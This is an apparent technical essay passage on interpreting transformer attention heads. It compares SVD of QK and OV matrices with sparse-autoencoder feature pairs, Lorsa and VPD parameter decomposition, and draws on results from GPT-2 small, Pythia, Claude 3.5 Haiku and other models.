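Take a small head that reads two features, $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and $f_2 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which are 45 degrees apart. Suppose it turns $f_1$ into the output $(1, 0)$ and $f_2$ into the output $(0, 1)$. Only one OV matrix does this:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & \sqrt{2} \end{pmatrix}$$

The natural description of this head has two parts, one for each feature. The SVD also has two parts, but they are different ones:

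$$\sigma_1 \approx 1.85, \quad u_1 \approx (-0.38,\ 0.92), \quad v_1 \approx (-0.71,\ 0.71)$$

$$\sigma_2 \approx 0.77, \quad u_2 \approx (0.92,\ 0.38), \quad v_2 \approx (0.71,\ 0.71)$$

Neither read direction matches a feature. The second lies halfway between the two features, 22.5 degrees from each, and the first is perpendicular to it. The write directions are mixed as well:

| Input | First term writes | Second term writes | Total |
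|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| $f_2$ | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| $f_1 + f_2$ | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

A careful researcher could label the second term "either feature" and the first "$f_2$ rather than $f_1$". Both labels would be true, and both would survive an ablation test. Removing the first term, for instance, makes the head write (0.5, 0.5) for either feature, so later layers can no longer tell them apart. But the labels describe a sum and a difference, and they hide the simpler fact that the head does two separate jobs. (Weighting the matrix by the data would separate the features here, but only if they vary independently and by different amounts, and only because the head writes them in perpendicular directions.)

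### More features than dimensions

The second objection is that a head can pass on more features than its SVD has terms. For example, three features can lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. An input that contains only the first has a reading of 1 along that feature and −0.5 along the other two, so a later component that ignores negative readings detects only the first. A head that copies this plane unchanged passes on all three features, but its SVD has only two terms. Researchers call this kind of packing superposition, and it works as long as few features are active at once.

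Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.125 in absolute value, so a head could carry several hundred features with modest interference if only a handful were present on any token. A set of 64 labels could not then describe them all. Whether heads do carry that many has to be tested, and the evidence from GPT-2 small (below) is less damaging to the SVD than this objection suggests.

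### Why the largest singular values can mislead

Another problem, shown in the last row of the table, is that the weaker term makes the entire contribution when both features are present in equal amounts. Weak terms also often contribute the most in Pythia's IOI heads.

Researchers can compare a trained matrix with a random one to investigate which part of the spectrum training has shaped. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, concluded that a network's learned information may be only in the largest singular values. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, reached a different conclusion about transformers after studying the language models BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B.

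Their baseline is the Marchenko–Pastur law. If the entries of a large $n$ by $m$ matrix (with $m \le n$) are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, nearly all its singular values fall between

$$s\sqrt{n}\,\Big(1 - \sqrt{m/n}\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad s\sqrt{n}\,\Big(1 + \sqrt{m/n}\Big)$$

The lower limit is zero for a square matrix, but for a matrix four times as long as it is wide, the range runs from 0.5 to 1.5 times $s\sqrt{n}$. Values outside the range are a sign of learning, and in non-square matrices training can push a value below the range as well as above it.

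They then checked whether the unusual singular vectors are related to the data. For each one, they found the most similar principal direction of the layer's activations. In one of BERT's MLP matrices, the vectors at both ends of the spectrum had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with their best match. A random vector's best match in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.1. The vectors in the middle of the spectrum had much lower similarities than those at the ends.

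The results for the attention matrices were less striking. In Pythia, the query, key and value matrices departed from the baseline only at the largest singular values. In Llama, where the key and value matrices aren't square, they departed at both the largest and the smallest. The attention-output matrices mostly looked random.

Staats and colleagues also removed singular values from every Pythia matrix of a given type, one tenth of the spectrum at a time. Removing the top tenth raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) the most. For query, key and value matrices, the increase got smaller further down the spectrum but didn't disappear. For the MLP matrices, removing the bottom tenth raised perplexity more than removing some of the middle tenths.

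Fine-tuning made the small singular values matter more. In a test of BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the error bars of five runs, but removing it afterwards lowered accuracy sharply. Removing the largest tenth at either point reduced accuracy to near chance. In the final version of *Small Singular Values Matter* (NeurIPS 2025), the smallest tenth could be the third most influential tenth after fine-tuning.

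These results don't carry over directly to individual heads. Staats and colleagues took the SVD of $W_Q$ with all heads stacked together and without $W_K$, so their singular values depend partly on each head's arbitrary internal coordinates. Their explanation for the small singular values may still apply. The $W_Q$ of a single head in GPT-2 small is 768 by 64. The singular values of a random matrix that size would run from 0.71 to 1.29 times $s\sqrt{n}$, so training could shrink one well below that range.

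A matrix can matter even when its spectrum looks random, as another of their experiments shows. They trained a small image classifier with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values, and it reached 46% accuracy. When they removed singular values making up 80% of the total in those layers, accuracy fell to chance. The same cut lowered the accuracy of a fully trained version only from 53.5% to 50%. In the frozen version, the later layers had evidently learned to depend on details of the random weights.

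*Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post, examines the QK matrices of single heads and finds that most heads in GPT-2 small have nearly flat spectra, close to what random matrices would give. The largest squared singular value is typically about four times the smallest, so the strongest of the 64 terms is only about twice as strong as the weakest. A direction's rank within such a head therefore means almost nothing. A few heads, mainly in early layers, have one or two dominant directions, and larger models tend to have more concentrated spectra. The post is a work in progress, and its figures should be recomputed, since in one place it gives the halfway point of GPT-2 as about layer 18, although the model has 12 layers.

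Even a dominant direction can encode something other than content. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Haoqi Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces tokens with abnormally large vectors to the leading singular vector of a matrix that approximates the modules involved. The paper didn't study single heads, but the top-ranked QK directions of GPT-2's three name movers also responded mainly to the first token of the prompt.

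### Scores as sums over feature pairs

The alternative is to take the directions from activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions chosen from a long list. The directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be far more of them than the vector has dimensions.

For attention, we apply this to the tokens on both sides. Write the residual stream at position $i$ as

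$$x_i = \beta + \sum_a z_{ia}\, f_a + \varepsilon_i$$

where $f_a$ is a feature, $z_{ia}$ is how active it is at that position, $\beta$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. Doing the same for position $j$ and multiplying out gives

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b z_{ia}\, z_{jb}\, \big(f_a\, W_Q W_K^\top f_b^\top\big) + \text{terms containing } \beta \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

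If "a name should come next" has activity 3 on the query token and "this is a name" has activity 2 on the key token, the pair adds 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 to the score when the number in brackets is 0.5. That number doesn't depend on the prompt, so researchers can compute it for every pair of features once they have an SAE. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calls it the pairwise attention potential.

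*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) was an early paper to break attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. It did this in Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on Othello moves. Later that year, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) traced circuits of SAE features, including those that create an important attention link.

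This decomposition fixes the angle and counting problems but is no longer exact. Its errors compound because the score is a product of two vectors. If the SAE captures 90% of what matters to the head on each side, the feature pairs account for only 81% of the score. The sum also accounts for only one score, while the attention weight depends on every other token's score too.

### Sparse dictionaries for QK in GPT-2 small

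Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, dealt with the softmax by changing what the dictionary has to reproduce. Many differences between queries or between keys affect only attention scores so low that the softmax maps them to nearly zero. An SAE trained to reproduce every detail of the residual stream uses much of its capacity on such differences.

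They trained two dictionaries of 2,400 features each for each of layers 2, 6 and 10. One predicts the queries of all 12 heads from the residual stream, and the other predicts the keys. The main training goal was to match the attention pattern after the softmax. An earlier version trained to reproduce the queries and keys themselves needed around 16,000 features for comparably good patterns, though they didn't tune it carefully.

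The next step was to find out which query features matter to which key features. With 2,400 features on each side and 12 heads, there are about 69 million combinations. A mask trained to keep the attention pattern accurate with as few combinations as possible left between 25,000 and 51,000 of them. It removed more than 99.9%, largely because 80–95% of the features had died in training. These features were never active, so deleting their pairs didn't affect accuracy. Among combinations of live features, the mask removed 80–90%.

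The number of live features, which bears on the counting objection, works out at 120 to 480 per dictionary. That is fewer than the 768 query dimensions across a layer's heads, so these dictionaries show no sign of superposition at the level of the layer. A single head has only 64 dimensions and could still have more features than dimensions, but only if it uses a large share of the layer's live features. Wynroe and Sharkey think attention may really depend on surprisingly few features, though they also suspect that better training would have kept more of them alive.

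The live features are also active unusually often. With 14 to 20 active at a time in each dictionary, the average live feature is active on roughly 3% to 17% of tokens. Superposition relies on features rarely being active, so this too fits better with a small number of features that don't have to share dimensions. One of the densest query features seems to make heads attend to the first token, so the first-token directions that the SVD finds are probably not just artifacts of the SVD.

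For a single pair of tokens, the saving over the SVD is smaller than you might expect from the 99.9% figure. There are between 196 and 400 pairs of active features, and if 10–20% of them survive the mask, about 20 to 80 pairs are left to examine for each head, compared with 64 singular terms. The advantage would have to come from the feature pairs being easier to interpret than the singular terms.

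Wynroe and Sharkey examined name mover 10.0 and head 10.7, which lowers the score of names it attends to. The same pair of query and key features contributes most to both heads' attention, and the key feature is active on names. Since the heads attend to names through the same features but have opposite effects on the names' scores, the difference must lie in their OV matrices. A second query feature is active on titles that a name should follow, and it also draws attention to names. Head 10.0 attends to names more strongly for some of these query features than for others. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that different name movers may specialize in different contexts, which would help explain why the model has several, but 10.0 is the only one they examined.

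But like the singular directions in 9.6, the labeled pairs explain why a head attends to names but not how it picks the one that isn't repeated. Wynroe and Sharkey found many other features and pairs extremely hard to interpret. Their reconstructed attention patterns recovered almost all the performance lost by deleting the original patterns, but that loss was small.

### Case studies in Claude 3.5 Haiku

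Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied feature pairs to a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wanted to fill a gap in attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a prompt. Earlier graphs held the attention weights fixed. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", such a graph shows that the "Sally" feature on the first "Sally" led to the answer "Sally", but not why the model attended to that token.

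They trained an SAE on the residual stream of every layer, and first worked out which heads carry each link. For a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer, each head contributes

$$a_{ij}\; z_{js}\, z_{it}\; \big(f_s\, W_V W_O\, f_t^\top\big)$$

where $a_{ij}$ is its attention weight. They then listed the feature pairs behind the scores of the heads that contribute most. The OV matrix thus picks the heads worth explaining, and the QK matrix supplies the explanation.

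On the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads seem to combine attention to any name with attention to names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from "Sally" only in the keys of those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. This required editing 3–10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads. Other heads apparently take over when the edited ones stop attending to "Sally", much like the backup heads in IOI.

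With "Aunt Mary Sue" in place of "Aunt Sally", two separate matches show up. "Mary" in the query matches "token after Mary" in the key, and "name of aunt/uncle" matches itself. The cross pairs contribute little. Suppose the two matches add 4 and 3 to the score, so the table of contributions is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

A single pair of QK directions can't produce this table. Its score is the query's projection onto one direction times the key's projection onto the other, so if both matches get nonzero scores, the cross pairs do too. The head needs at least two direction pairs. Kamath and colleagues call even the two-match picture a dramatic oversimplification.

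In the next case, the model completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". Suppressing "opposite" features on the query side made the model offer synonyms of "small" instead, such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* studied a similar prompt in a model with artificially sparse attention, where five query–key pairs carried 80% of the attribution from "large" to "small". It describes its results as agreeing with those of Kamath and colleagues, but they agree only loosely, because the "opposite" features in the sparse model acted mainly through the keys.

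When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, "concordance heads" attend from the color to "banana" if the two fit, and "discordance heads" do so if they don't. The model doesn't seem to recall the banana's color first and then compare it with the one in the question. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of even one such head could be enough to change the answer. The same heads also check sums, attending more or less strongly to the "5" in "18+5=23" depending on whether the numbers fit. Here too, the model doesn't seem to work out the answer first.

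In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the heads attend to a "correct answer" feature on the option "1945", and steering that feature supported this account. But the method couldn't explain how the model determines that 1945 is correct, because the inputs from other tokens were lost in the SAE's error terms. The method also doesn't automatically find the features that keep a head from attending elsewhere, and it is limited by rotary position embeddings, which add positional effects that the residual stream doesn't contain.

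Each head's label also comes from the prompt being studied, and Kamath and colleagues don't expect the heads to have only those roles. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) have since built *HeadVis*, an interactive tool for investigating attention heads, modeled on tools that show where a feature is active across a model's data. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) aims for more general descriptions by turning feature pairs into rules in which a given output feature becomes more or less likely when feature $a$ appears somewhere before feature $b$.

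### What the SVD still offers

The SVD needs no training or data, and its terms sum exactly to the head's matrix. Contrastive covariances also need no training, but a researcher has to choose the variable first. An SAE takes far more work, and a second one trained with different settings may give a different list of features.

Some properties first found through features can also be found from the weights alone. Kamath and colleagues noticed that the eigenvalues of the QK matrix are mostly positive in concordance heads and mostly negative in discordance heads. Anyone could have found this difference without an SAE, but discovering that the heads are comparing fruit with colors requires the features. The singular values alone wouldn't show the difference, because they are never negative.

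Singular vectors that mix features can still span the right subspace. In the 45-degree example, $u_1$ and $u_2$ span the plane that contains both features, so patching the two terms together transfers both features intact. The same holds if the plane contains three features, though we can't learn from the SVD that there are three. This helps only when a small group of terms is enough, because all 64 together span everything the head can read.

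Some evidence also suggests that the mixing isn't severe in every head. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella found that one to four singular terms are typically enough to account for each attention score in the IOI heads of Pythia-160M. If those heads mixed their features as in the example, where a single active feature spreads its output equally over both terms, many terms should contribute to each score. The heads may be a favorable case, because they need to carry so little information for the IOI task.

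The two approaches can also be combined. Given a query feature $f_a$ from an SAE, the key direction that attracts it most is exactly $f_a W_Q W_K^\top$, so the key side needs no second dictionary and adds no error. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) does something similar for MLP layers simple enough to decompose exactly into eigenvectors for any chosen output direction. In image classifiers, removing the weaker eigenvectors did not hurt performance. In a language model, the paper started from SAE features and found a small circuit that flips the sentiment of the next word after "not". Applied to attention, this method would use SAE features to choose which directions to study and compute the rest from the weights.

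## Do the natural units lie inside single heads at all?

An SVD of one head's matrix can only find units that lie inside that head. That may be too narrow for GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. Several inhibition heads there write the same kind of signal, and steering head 9.9 through a list of objects required one direction from each of three heads. If a layer spreads one computation over several heads, splitting each head separately breaks up the computation, however well we choose the directions.

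### Three jobs for two heads

A layer may contain more units of attention than heads, where a unit is one rule for moving one kind of information between tokens. Researchers at Anthropic described this possibility in 2023 and called it attention superposition, by analogy with the way models pack many features into few dimensions. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a toy model from Anthropic in which five known units share two heads.

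A unit can be spread across two heads so that an SVD of either head alone misses it. Suppose head A writes $(1, 1)$ whenever it attends to a suitable token, head B writes $(1, -1)$, and each writes nothing otherwise. Only A attends to dates, only B attends to places, and both attend to names. The layer then writes $(1, 1)$ for a date, $(1, -1)$ for a place and $(2, 0)$ for a name, so later layers can distinguish all three. But an SVD of A returns the direction $(1, 1)$ and an SVD of B returns $(1, -1)$ (scaled to unit length), and neither is the direction that stands for a name. Ablating a whole head is misleading too, because without A the layer writes $(1, -1)$ for a name, which is what it normally writes for a place.

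He et al. see signs of attention superposition in trained models. Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", also complete acronyms, copy words and help compare numbers. Features that SAEs learn from a layer's output also often depend on several heads at once. The first observation only shows that one head can do several tasks, which splitting the head could separate. The second is a bigger problem, because splitting a single head can't recover a feature that depends on several.

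### Replacing twelve heads with thousands

He and colleagues' method, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), trains a new attention layer to reproduce the output of an existing one from the same input. The new layer has far more heads, and each of them reads a single direction $w_V$ and writes a single direction $w_O$:

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,(x_j w_V) \qquad\qquad \text{output}_i = z_i\,w_O$$

Each small head therefore has an OV matrix of rank one. At each token, only the small heads with the largest values of $z_i$ contribute to the output. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replace the 12 heads of each layer, and 64 contribute at each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 small heads replace the 32 heads of each layer, and 128 contribute. Both replacements have eight times as many parameters as the original layer.

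The QK matrices couldn't shrink in the same way. When He and colleagues gave the small heads fewer query and key dimensions than the original heads have, the reconstruction got much worse, even though they held the total number of parameters fixed. So they kept all 64 dimensions in Pythia and saved parameters by having each group of 64 small heads share one QK matrix, which leaves 96 different QK matrices per layer. They suggest that some units may need many QK dimensions, as an induction head would if it has to match any possible previous token. Consistent with this, Merullo and colleagues did not find a single channel from a previous-token head to an induction head.

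In Lorsa, a group of small heads that shares a QK matrix is almost an ordinary head with a sparsity rule on its OV dimensions, according to He and colleagues. This raises the question of whether Lorsa finds new attention patterns or only new ways to divide up what the original heads copy. He and colleagues compared a Lorsa layer whose QK weights were frozen at the original heads' values with one that learned its own from a random start. The frozen version failed to explain 12.4% of the variance in the original output, compared with 11.3% for the other. They take this as evidence that Lorsa learns something the original QK weights lack. But the gap is small, which also suggests that the original attention patterns are nearly good enough.

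To measure how many original heads a unit draws on, they divided each small head's output among the original heads and counted the fewest heads that cover 90% of it. In Pythia-160M, about half of the units come mainly from one head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and an eighth from more than three. (The main text of the paper puts the share that spreads across heads at only about 25%, which matches the units that need three or more.)

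This measure can't distinguish superposition from redundancy. For example, one small head in layer 5 handles induction only for the word "you", and it draws almost equally on original heads 5.0 and 5.7. Both are induction heads, so perhaps each does the whole job on its own. To find out, we could ablate 5.0 and check whether 5.7 still supplies a weaker "you" signal or, as in the example of dates and places, a signal that later layers would treat as a different one.

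The small heads are about as easy to describe as SAE features. GPT-4o wrote a description of each unit from its strongest examples, then tried to predict the unit's activity from that description. Across 24 comparisons in Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored better in 6, worse in 3 and about the same in 15. Many units are narrower versions of known heads, such as one that performs induction only on last names.

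In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found units that fetch numbers for arithmetic. On the prompt "36+62=", three of them pick up the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. Each unit follows a simple rule, but we need all three to know which number the model fetched.

Most of Lorsa's small heads never become active, which wastes much of the extra capacity. He et al. also looked for pairs of small heads in which one feeds the other's queries or keys, as the inhibition heads do for the name movers in the IOI circuit, but found none in early attempts. So far, Lorsa can list what single layers do but can't replace the links between heads in that circuit.

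### Splitting the weights of a whole layer

A Lorsa layer is a new network that imitates the original. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) instead splits the model's existing weights, and it does not treat the heads separately. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published the method in May 2026 in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

VPD puts the query matrices of all the heads in a layer side by side as one large $W_Q$, and does the same for keys, values and outputs. It then writes each large matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents,

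$$W \approx \sum_c r_c\,w_c^\top$$

where $r_c$ is the direction that subcomponent $c$ reads and $w_c$ the direction that it writes. The directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows. A leftover matrix, which training keeps small, makes the sum exact. For the query matrix, $w_c$ runs through the internal coordinates of every head in the layer, so one subcomponent can shape the queries of all of them.

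Many different sums satisfy this equation, so it barely constrains the subcomponents. VPD chooses among the sums based on which subcomponents the model's output depends on. A second network, trained along with the subcomponents, predicts a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at each token. A value of 0 means the network predicts that we could remove the subcomponent at that token, completely or partly, without changing the model's output, and a value of 1 means it predicts that we couldn't.

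To test these predictions, the training procedure multiplies each subcomponent by a mask between $g$ and 1, then measures the KL divergence between the outputs of the masked model and the original. It draws some masks at random and finds others by gradient ascent, searching for the permitted combination that increases the divergence most. Another loss term pushes the causal importances down, so that as few subcomponents as possible count as needed on any one token.

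Testing many combinations matters because two subcomponents can cancel each other. Suppose one adds 5 along some direction and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes every unneeded subcomponent at once would pass with both marked as unneeded. But removing only one changes the output by 5. VPD's random and adversarial masks will eventually remove just one, so both need a high causal importance.

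The same rule makes VPD less likely to produce overly specific parts. SAEs given more features tend to split a broad feature into many narrow ones. If VPD did this, the narrow parts marked as unneeded on a token would still overlap with the one in use, and switching some of them on would make the output too large. In runs with between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents, the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000.

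A rank-one subcomponent can still combine two unrelated functions, such as one for strongly positive readings and one for strongly negative readings. The developers saw signs of this in some runs and added a penalty that grows a little faster than the number of tokens on which a subcomponent matters. If a subcomponent is fully important on $n$ tokens of a batch, its penalty is proportional to $n \log_2(1+n)$. This quantity is about 9,970 for one subcomponent needed on 1,000 tokens, but about 8,970 in total for two needed on 500 tokens each, so the penalty favors separating them.

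### How well the pieces reproduce the model

The developers applied VPD to a language model they had trained themselves, with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. They divided its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these ended up alive, meaning that the model measurably needs them for at least some tokens, and it needs an average of 205 per token. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different masks and without the leftover matrices. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

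| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks between $g$ and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with $g$ above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with $g$ above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A rise from 2.71 to 2.94 means the model gives the correct next token about 21% less probability, on a geometric average. That is fairly good for a model that runs on about 2% of its live parts. But the model does better with random masks, which leave the supposedly unneeded parts partly on, so those parts evidently still contribute.

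The decomposition holds up much less well against deliberately chosen masks. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160 steps, when the masked model assigns practically no probability to the right tokens. For comparison, setting every weight matrix to zero gives 67. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable. An adversary with thousands of masks to adjust can also combine many small effects that would never line up by chance. Still, the training aims for a decomposition whose unneeded parts can be removed in any combination, and the trained decomposition achieves this only against a weak adversary.

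Even a weak adversary makes the required circuit much larger. On "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The developers first searched without adversarial masks for a small set of subcomponents sufficient for this prediction, and found six. With only those six, the probability rises to 0.895. Four of them carry information about "princess" to the next token, and the other two respond to "lost" and favor a pronoun. But four steps of adversarial search over the other subcomponents push the probability below 0.0005. When the developers trained the selection against such attacks, they needed 150 subcomponents, and the probability under attack was still only 0.443.

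The small circuit contains parts that favor "her" but not the parts that suppress other answers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests that the same problem probably affects most earlier work that finds circuits by masking. The singular-value masks that Ahmad and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small are worth checking for this problem. Nobody has reported how those circuits perform when an adversary chooses what replaces the missing parts.

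### From subcomponents to attention scores

VPD splits $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately, which is a bad idea with the SVD because a head's internal coordinates are arbitrary. VPD largely avoids this problem. Two of its five losses compare the masked model's outputs with the original's, two penalize high causal importances, and none of these four depends directly on the choice of coordinates. Only the fifth, which keeps the leftover matrices small, does. The scores then come from pairs of subcomponents. For one head $h$, write its share of the two matrices as

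$$W_Q^h = \sum_c r_c\,q_{c,h}^\top \qquad\qquad W_K^h = \sum_d s_d\,k_{d,h}^\top$$

Here $q_{c,h}$ and $k_{d,h}$ are the pieces of the written directions that belong to head $h$, with 128 numbers each. Multiplying out gives

$$W_Q^h (W_K^h)^\top = \sum_c \sum_d r_c\,\big(q_{c,h}^\top k_{d,h}\big)\,s_d^\top$$

so the pair $(c, d)$ adds $(x_i r_c)\,(q_{c,h}^\top k_{d,h})\,(x_j s_d)$ to the score from token $i$ to token $j$. Suppose the query subcomponent has a reading of 2 on "is", the key subcomponent has a reading of 3 on "it", and the number in the middle is 0.5. The pair then adds 3 to the score. In another head where the middle number is 0, the same pair has no effect.

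The read directions $r_c$ and $s_d$ have no index $h$ because all the heads in a layer share them. Only the number in the middle depends on the head. Because the model uses rotary position embeddings, this number is $q_{c,h}^\top R_\tau\,k_{d,h}$, which changes with the distance $\tau$ between the tokens. The same pair of read directions can therefore raise attention to nearby tokens in one head and to distant tokens in another.

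In layer 1 (counting from 0), which the developers studied most closely, only 15 query and 48 key subcomponents are alive. They form 720 pairs, slightly fewer than the 768 QK terms that separate SVDs of the six heads would give, but involve far fewer directions. Layer 1 is also the easiest layer to describe, with 848 live subcomponents across all its matrices, compared with 1,943 to 3,709 in each of the other layers.

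### Looking at the previous token

The query subcomponent q:316 matters on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent k:329 on 99.8%, so this pair is active almost regardless of the text's content. The pair's contribution is strong for tokens a short distance back and weak or negative further away. This pattern is clearest in head 1, which puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but it also appears in other heads in the layer.

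The rotary embeddings here make a pair's strength vary with distance, so one pair can favor recent tokens. A single position term in GPT-2 can hardly do this.

Removing q:316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, whereas removing other query subcomponents made almost no difference to the average attention. This is good causal evidence that q:316 matters, but it isn't specific to the previous token, because q:316 also contributes to other attention patterns, including the one described next. Removing only the joint contribution of q:316 and k:329 to the attention scores is a better test, and it had a similar effect on attention in the prompts shown.

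The query subcomponent q:316 may be one computation spread across several heads or a separate computation in each. It consists of six vectors $q_{316,h}$, one for each head, which count as one subcomponent only because they share the read direction $r_{316}$. That direction is active almost everywhere, so it works rather like a constant. Six heads that had each learned independently to attend to recent tokens could all use the same constant input, and VPD would then describe them with a single query subcomponent.

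The heads also seem to copy different information, which is a reason not to treat them as one unit. The developers compared the heads' OV matrices, weighted by data. Excluding head 4, which hardly attends to recent tokens, the heads overlap about as much as random matrices would, with slightly less overlap on the reading side and slightly more on the writing side. Duplicate heads should overlap heavily. The developers suggest that the layer uses several heads to bring forward more information than one head could read, which is possible because one head can read only 128 of the 768 dimensions. These weak effects are consistent with heads that share a rule for where to attend but differ in what they copy.

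### Looking for punctuation

The key subcomponent k:119 responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and to some common words such as "the" and "and". It matters on 16% of tokens. Together with q:316, it draws attention to these boundaries in most heads, at distances that vary by head. Head 4 can keep attending to a boundary many tokens back, heads 0 and 5 attend a few tokens back, and head 1 mostly makes boundary tokens attend to themselves.

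The developers guess that this helps the model close brackets or continue lists. One of their circuits gives the guess some support. After "<u,v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547, and the adversarially selected circuit keeps both k:329 and k:119 at the opening bracket. Removing the circuit's layer 1 output subcomponents at "v" lowers the probability to 0.015. This shows that the model needs information passing through this layer on this prompt, but not how much of the effect is due to k:119 and how much to ordinary attention to recent tokens.

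A description of this behavior in terms of the pair must still include the heads. When q:316 and k:119 are both active, we know that some heads will attend to a comma. To predict whether the attention will go to a comma 3 tokens back or one 30 tokens back, we also need to know how the pair's strength changes with distance in each head.

### Recognizing "it is" and "there is"

The third case depends much more on the text's content. The query subcomponent q:308 has a strong reading on linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remain", but it is usually causally important only when words like "it", "there" or "here" come before the verb, as in "there is a problem" or "it appears likely". After "she" or "they", the reading can be just as strong, but the subcomponent makes no difference.

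This follows from the formula for pairs, in which a large query reading adds nothing to a score unless an earlier token has a large reading for a matching key. The key subcomponent k:218 responds to "it", while k:485 responds most strongly to "there" and also to "here" and "it". Both have a large middle number with q:308, so a linking verb attends back to "it" or "there" if either is present. Otherwise, q:308 has nothing to match.

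The two keys overlap but are not duplicates. In "make it probable", k:218 draws attention to "it" and k:485 does not. The keys share four of the value subcomponents most likely to matter alongside them, but another, v:448, tends to matter only alongside k:485. The detector also sometimes wrongly links a verb late in a text to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, because the pair remains strong at long distances. The evidence is mainly attention patterns on selected prompts and causal importance values. A direct test would remove the pair from the scores on sentences like these and measure how the next-word predictions change.

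Both interactions are strongest in head 3, weaker in head 5, and almost absent from the other four heads. An analysis of head 3 alone would probably have found most of this behavior. Of the three cases, this one has the most specific content and comes closest to fitting inside a single head. The other two spread across more heads, and both depend on a query component that is active nearly all the time.

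### Built to cross heads

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that most query and key subcomponents in layer 1 have nonzero weights in every head, but calls this only weak evidence of computations that span heads. The evidence may be even weaker, because the size of a subcomponent's weights in a head depends partly on the arbitrary scale of that head's internal coordinates.

The training also favors subcomponents that cross heads, because it penalizes each subcomponent in use regardless of how many heads it covers. If six heads read the same direction for their queries, one subcomponent for all six incurs a sixth of the penalty of six separate ones. Merging them is possible only if the heads do read the same direction, so the result is some evidence about the model, though it also reflects how VPD counts parts.

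We could measure how much it matters that subcomponents span heads by rerunning VPD with each subcomponent confined to a single head. If the confined version needed many more subcomponents to reach the same loss under the same adversarial search, the natural units would seem to cross heads. If it needed few more, or if the extras were nearly all copies of q:316 and k:329, heads would remain a sensible boundary for most purposes. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

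### An outside test

Nearly everything known about VPD's attention subcomponents comes from its developers' study of one small model. The main outside test so far is in *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026), which trained VPD on one weight matrix in each of three existing models, with an average of 32 subcomponents active. It then gave a language model five texts, four on which a subcomponent was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out, a task where random guessing scores 0.20.

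| Matrix | VPD | Rival method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first MLP matrix of layer 0 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2 2B, second MLP matrix of layer 13 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B, attention output matrix of layer 17 | 0.22 | 0.57 |

On the two larger models, VPD's subcomponents could be recognized no better than chance, even when those with low causal importance were left out of the test. Removing the subcomponents that seemed most relevant to a feature was also no more precise than removing random ones.

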